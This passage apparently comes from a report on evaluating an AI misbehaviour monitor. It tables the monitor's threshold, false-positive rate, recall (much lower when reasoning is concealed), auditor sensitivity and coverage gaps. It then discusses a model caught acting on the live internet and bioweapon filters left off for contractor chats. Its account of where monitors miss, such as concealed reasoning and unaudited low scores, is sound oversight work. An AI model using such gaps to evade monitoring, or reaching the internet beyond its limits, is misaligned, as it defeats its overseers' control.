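| Benign sample | 20,000 random trajectories, one run per task; auditors checked the 100 highest scores |
| Threshold | 84th-highest benign score, for a limit of 0.5% with at most a 5% risk of exceeding it |
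| Realised false-positive rate | 4,920 false alarms in about 999,900 benign trajectories, or 0.49% |
| Recall, staged with open reasoning | 45 of 50, each from a different family: 90% (78% to 97%) |
| Recall, staged with concealed reasoning | 8 of 20, each from a different family: 40% (19% to 64%) |
| Recall, natural | 6 of 7: 86% (42% to nearly 100%); the prompt's author had read all seven |
| Auditor sensitivity | 20 of 30 planted cases recognised: 67% (47% to 83%) |
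| Sampling below the threshold | 1,000 audits from the 20,000 trajectories just below it, no misses found; at most 6 misses a week there, or 12 if auditors recognise only half |
| Delay | Median time from action to alarm, from alarm to review and from review to fix |
| Known gaps | No audits of the lowest 97.5% of scores; no test cases for misleading omissions |

The recall entries give counts as well as percentages. There is no combined figure because it would depend on the mix of test cases the testers chose.

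Reporting the delay in three parts shows which parts are slow. When OpenAI's monitoring caught a model on the live internet in September, a review began within 20 minutes, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the run continued for another 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it.

A gap in coverage can matter more than anything else in the table. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology weren't running on contractors' traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. All 92 had been flagged, so reading them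 could not put a limit on how much Sonnet 5 had missed. If staff had also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged chats and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would have put the harmful share at 0.1% at most, which is still up to 133,000 of 133 million chats.
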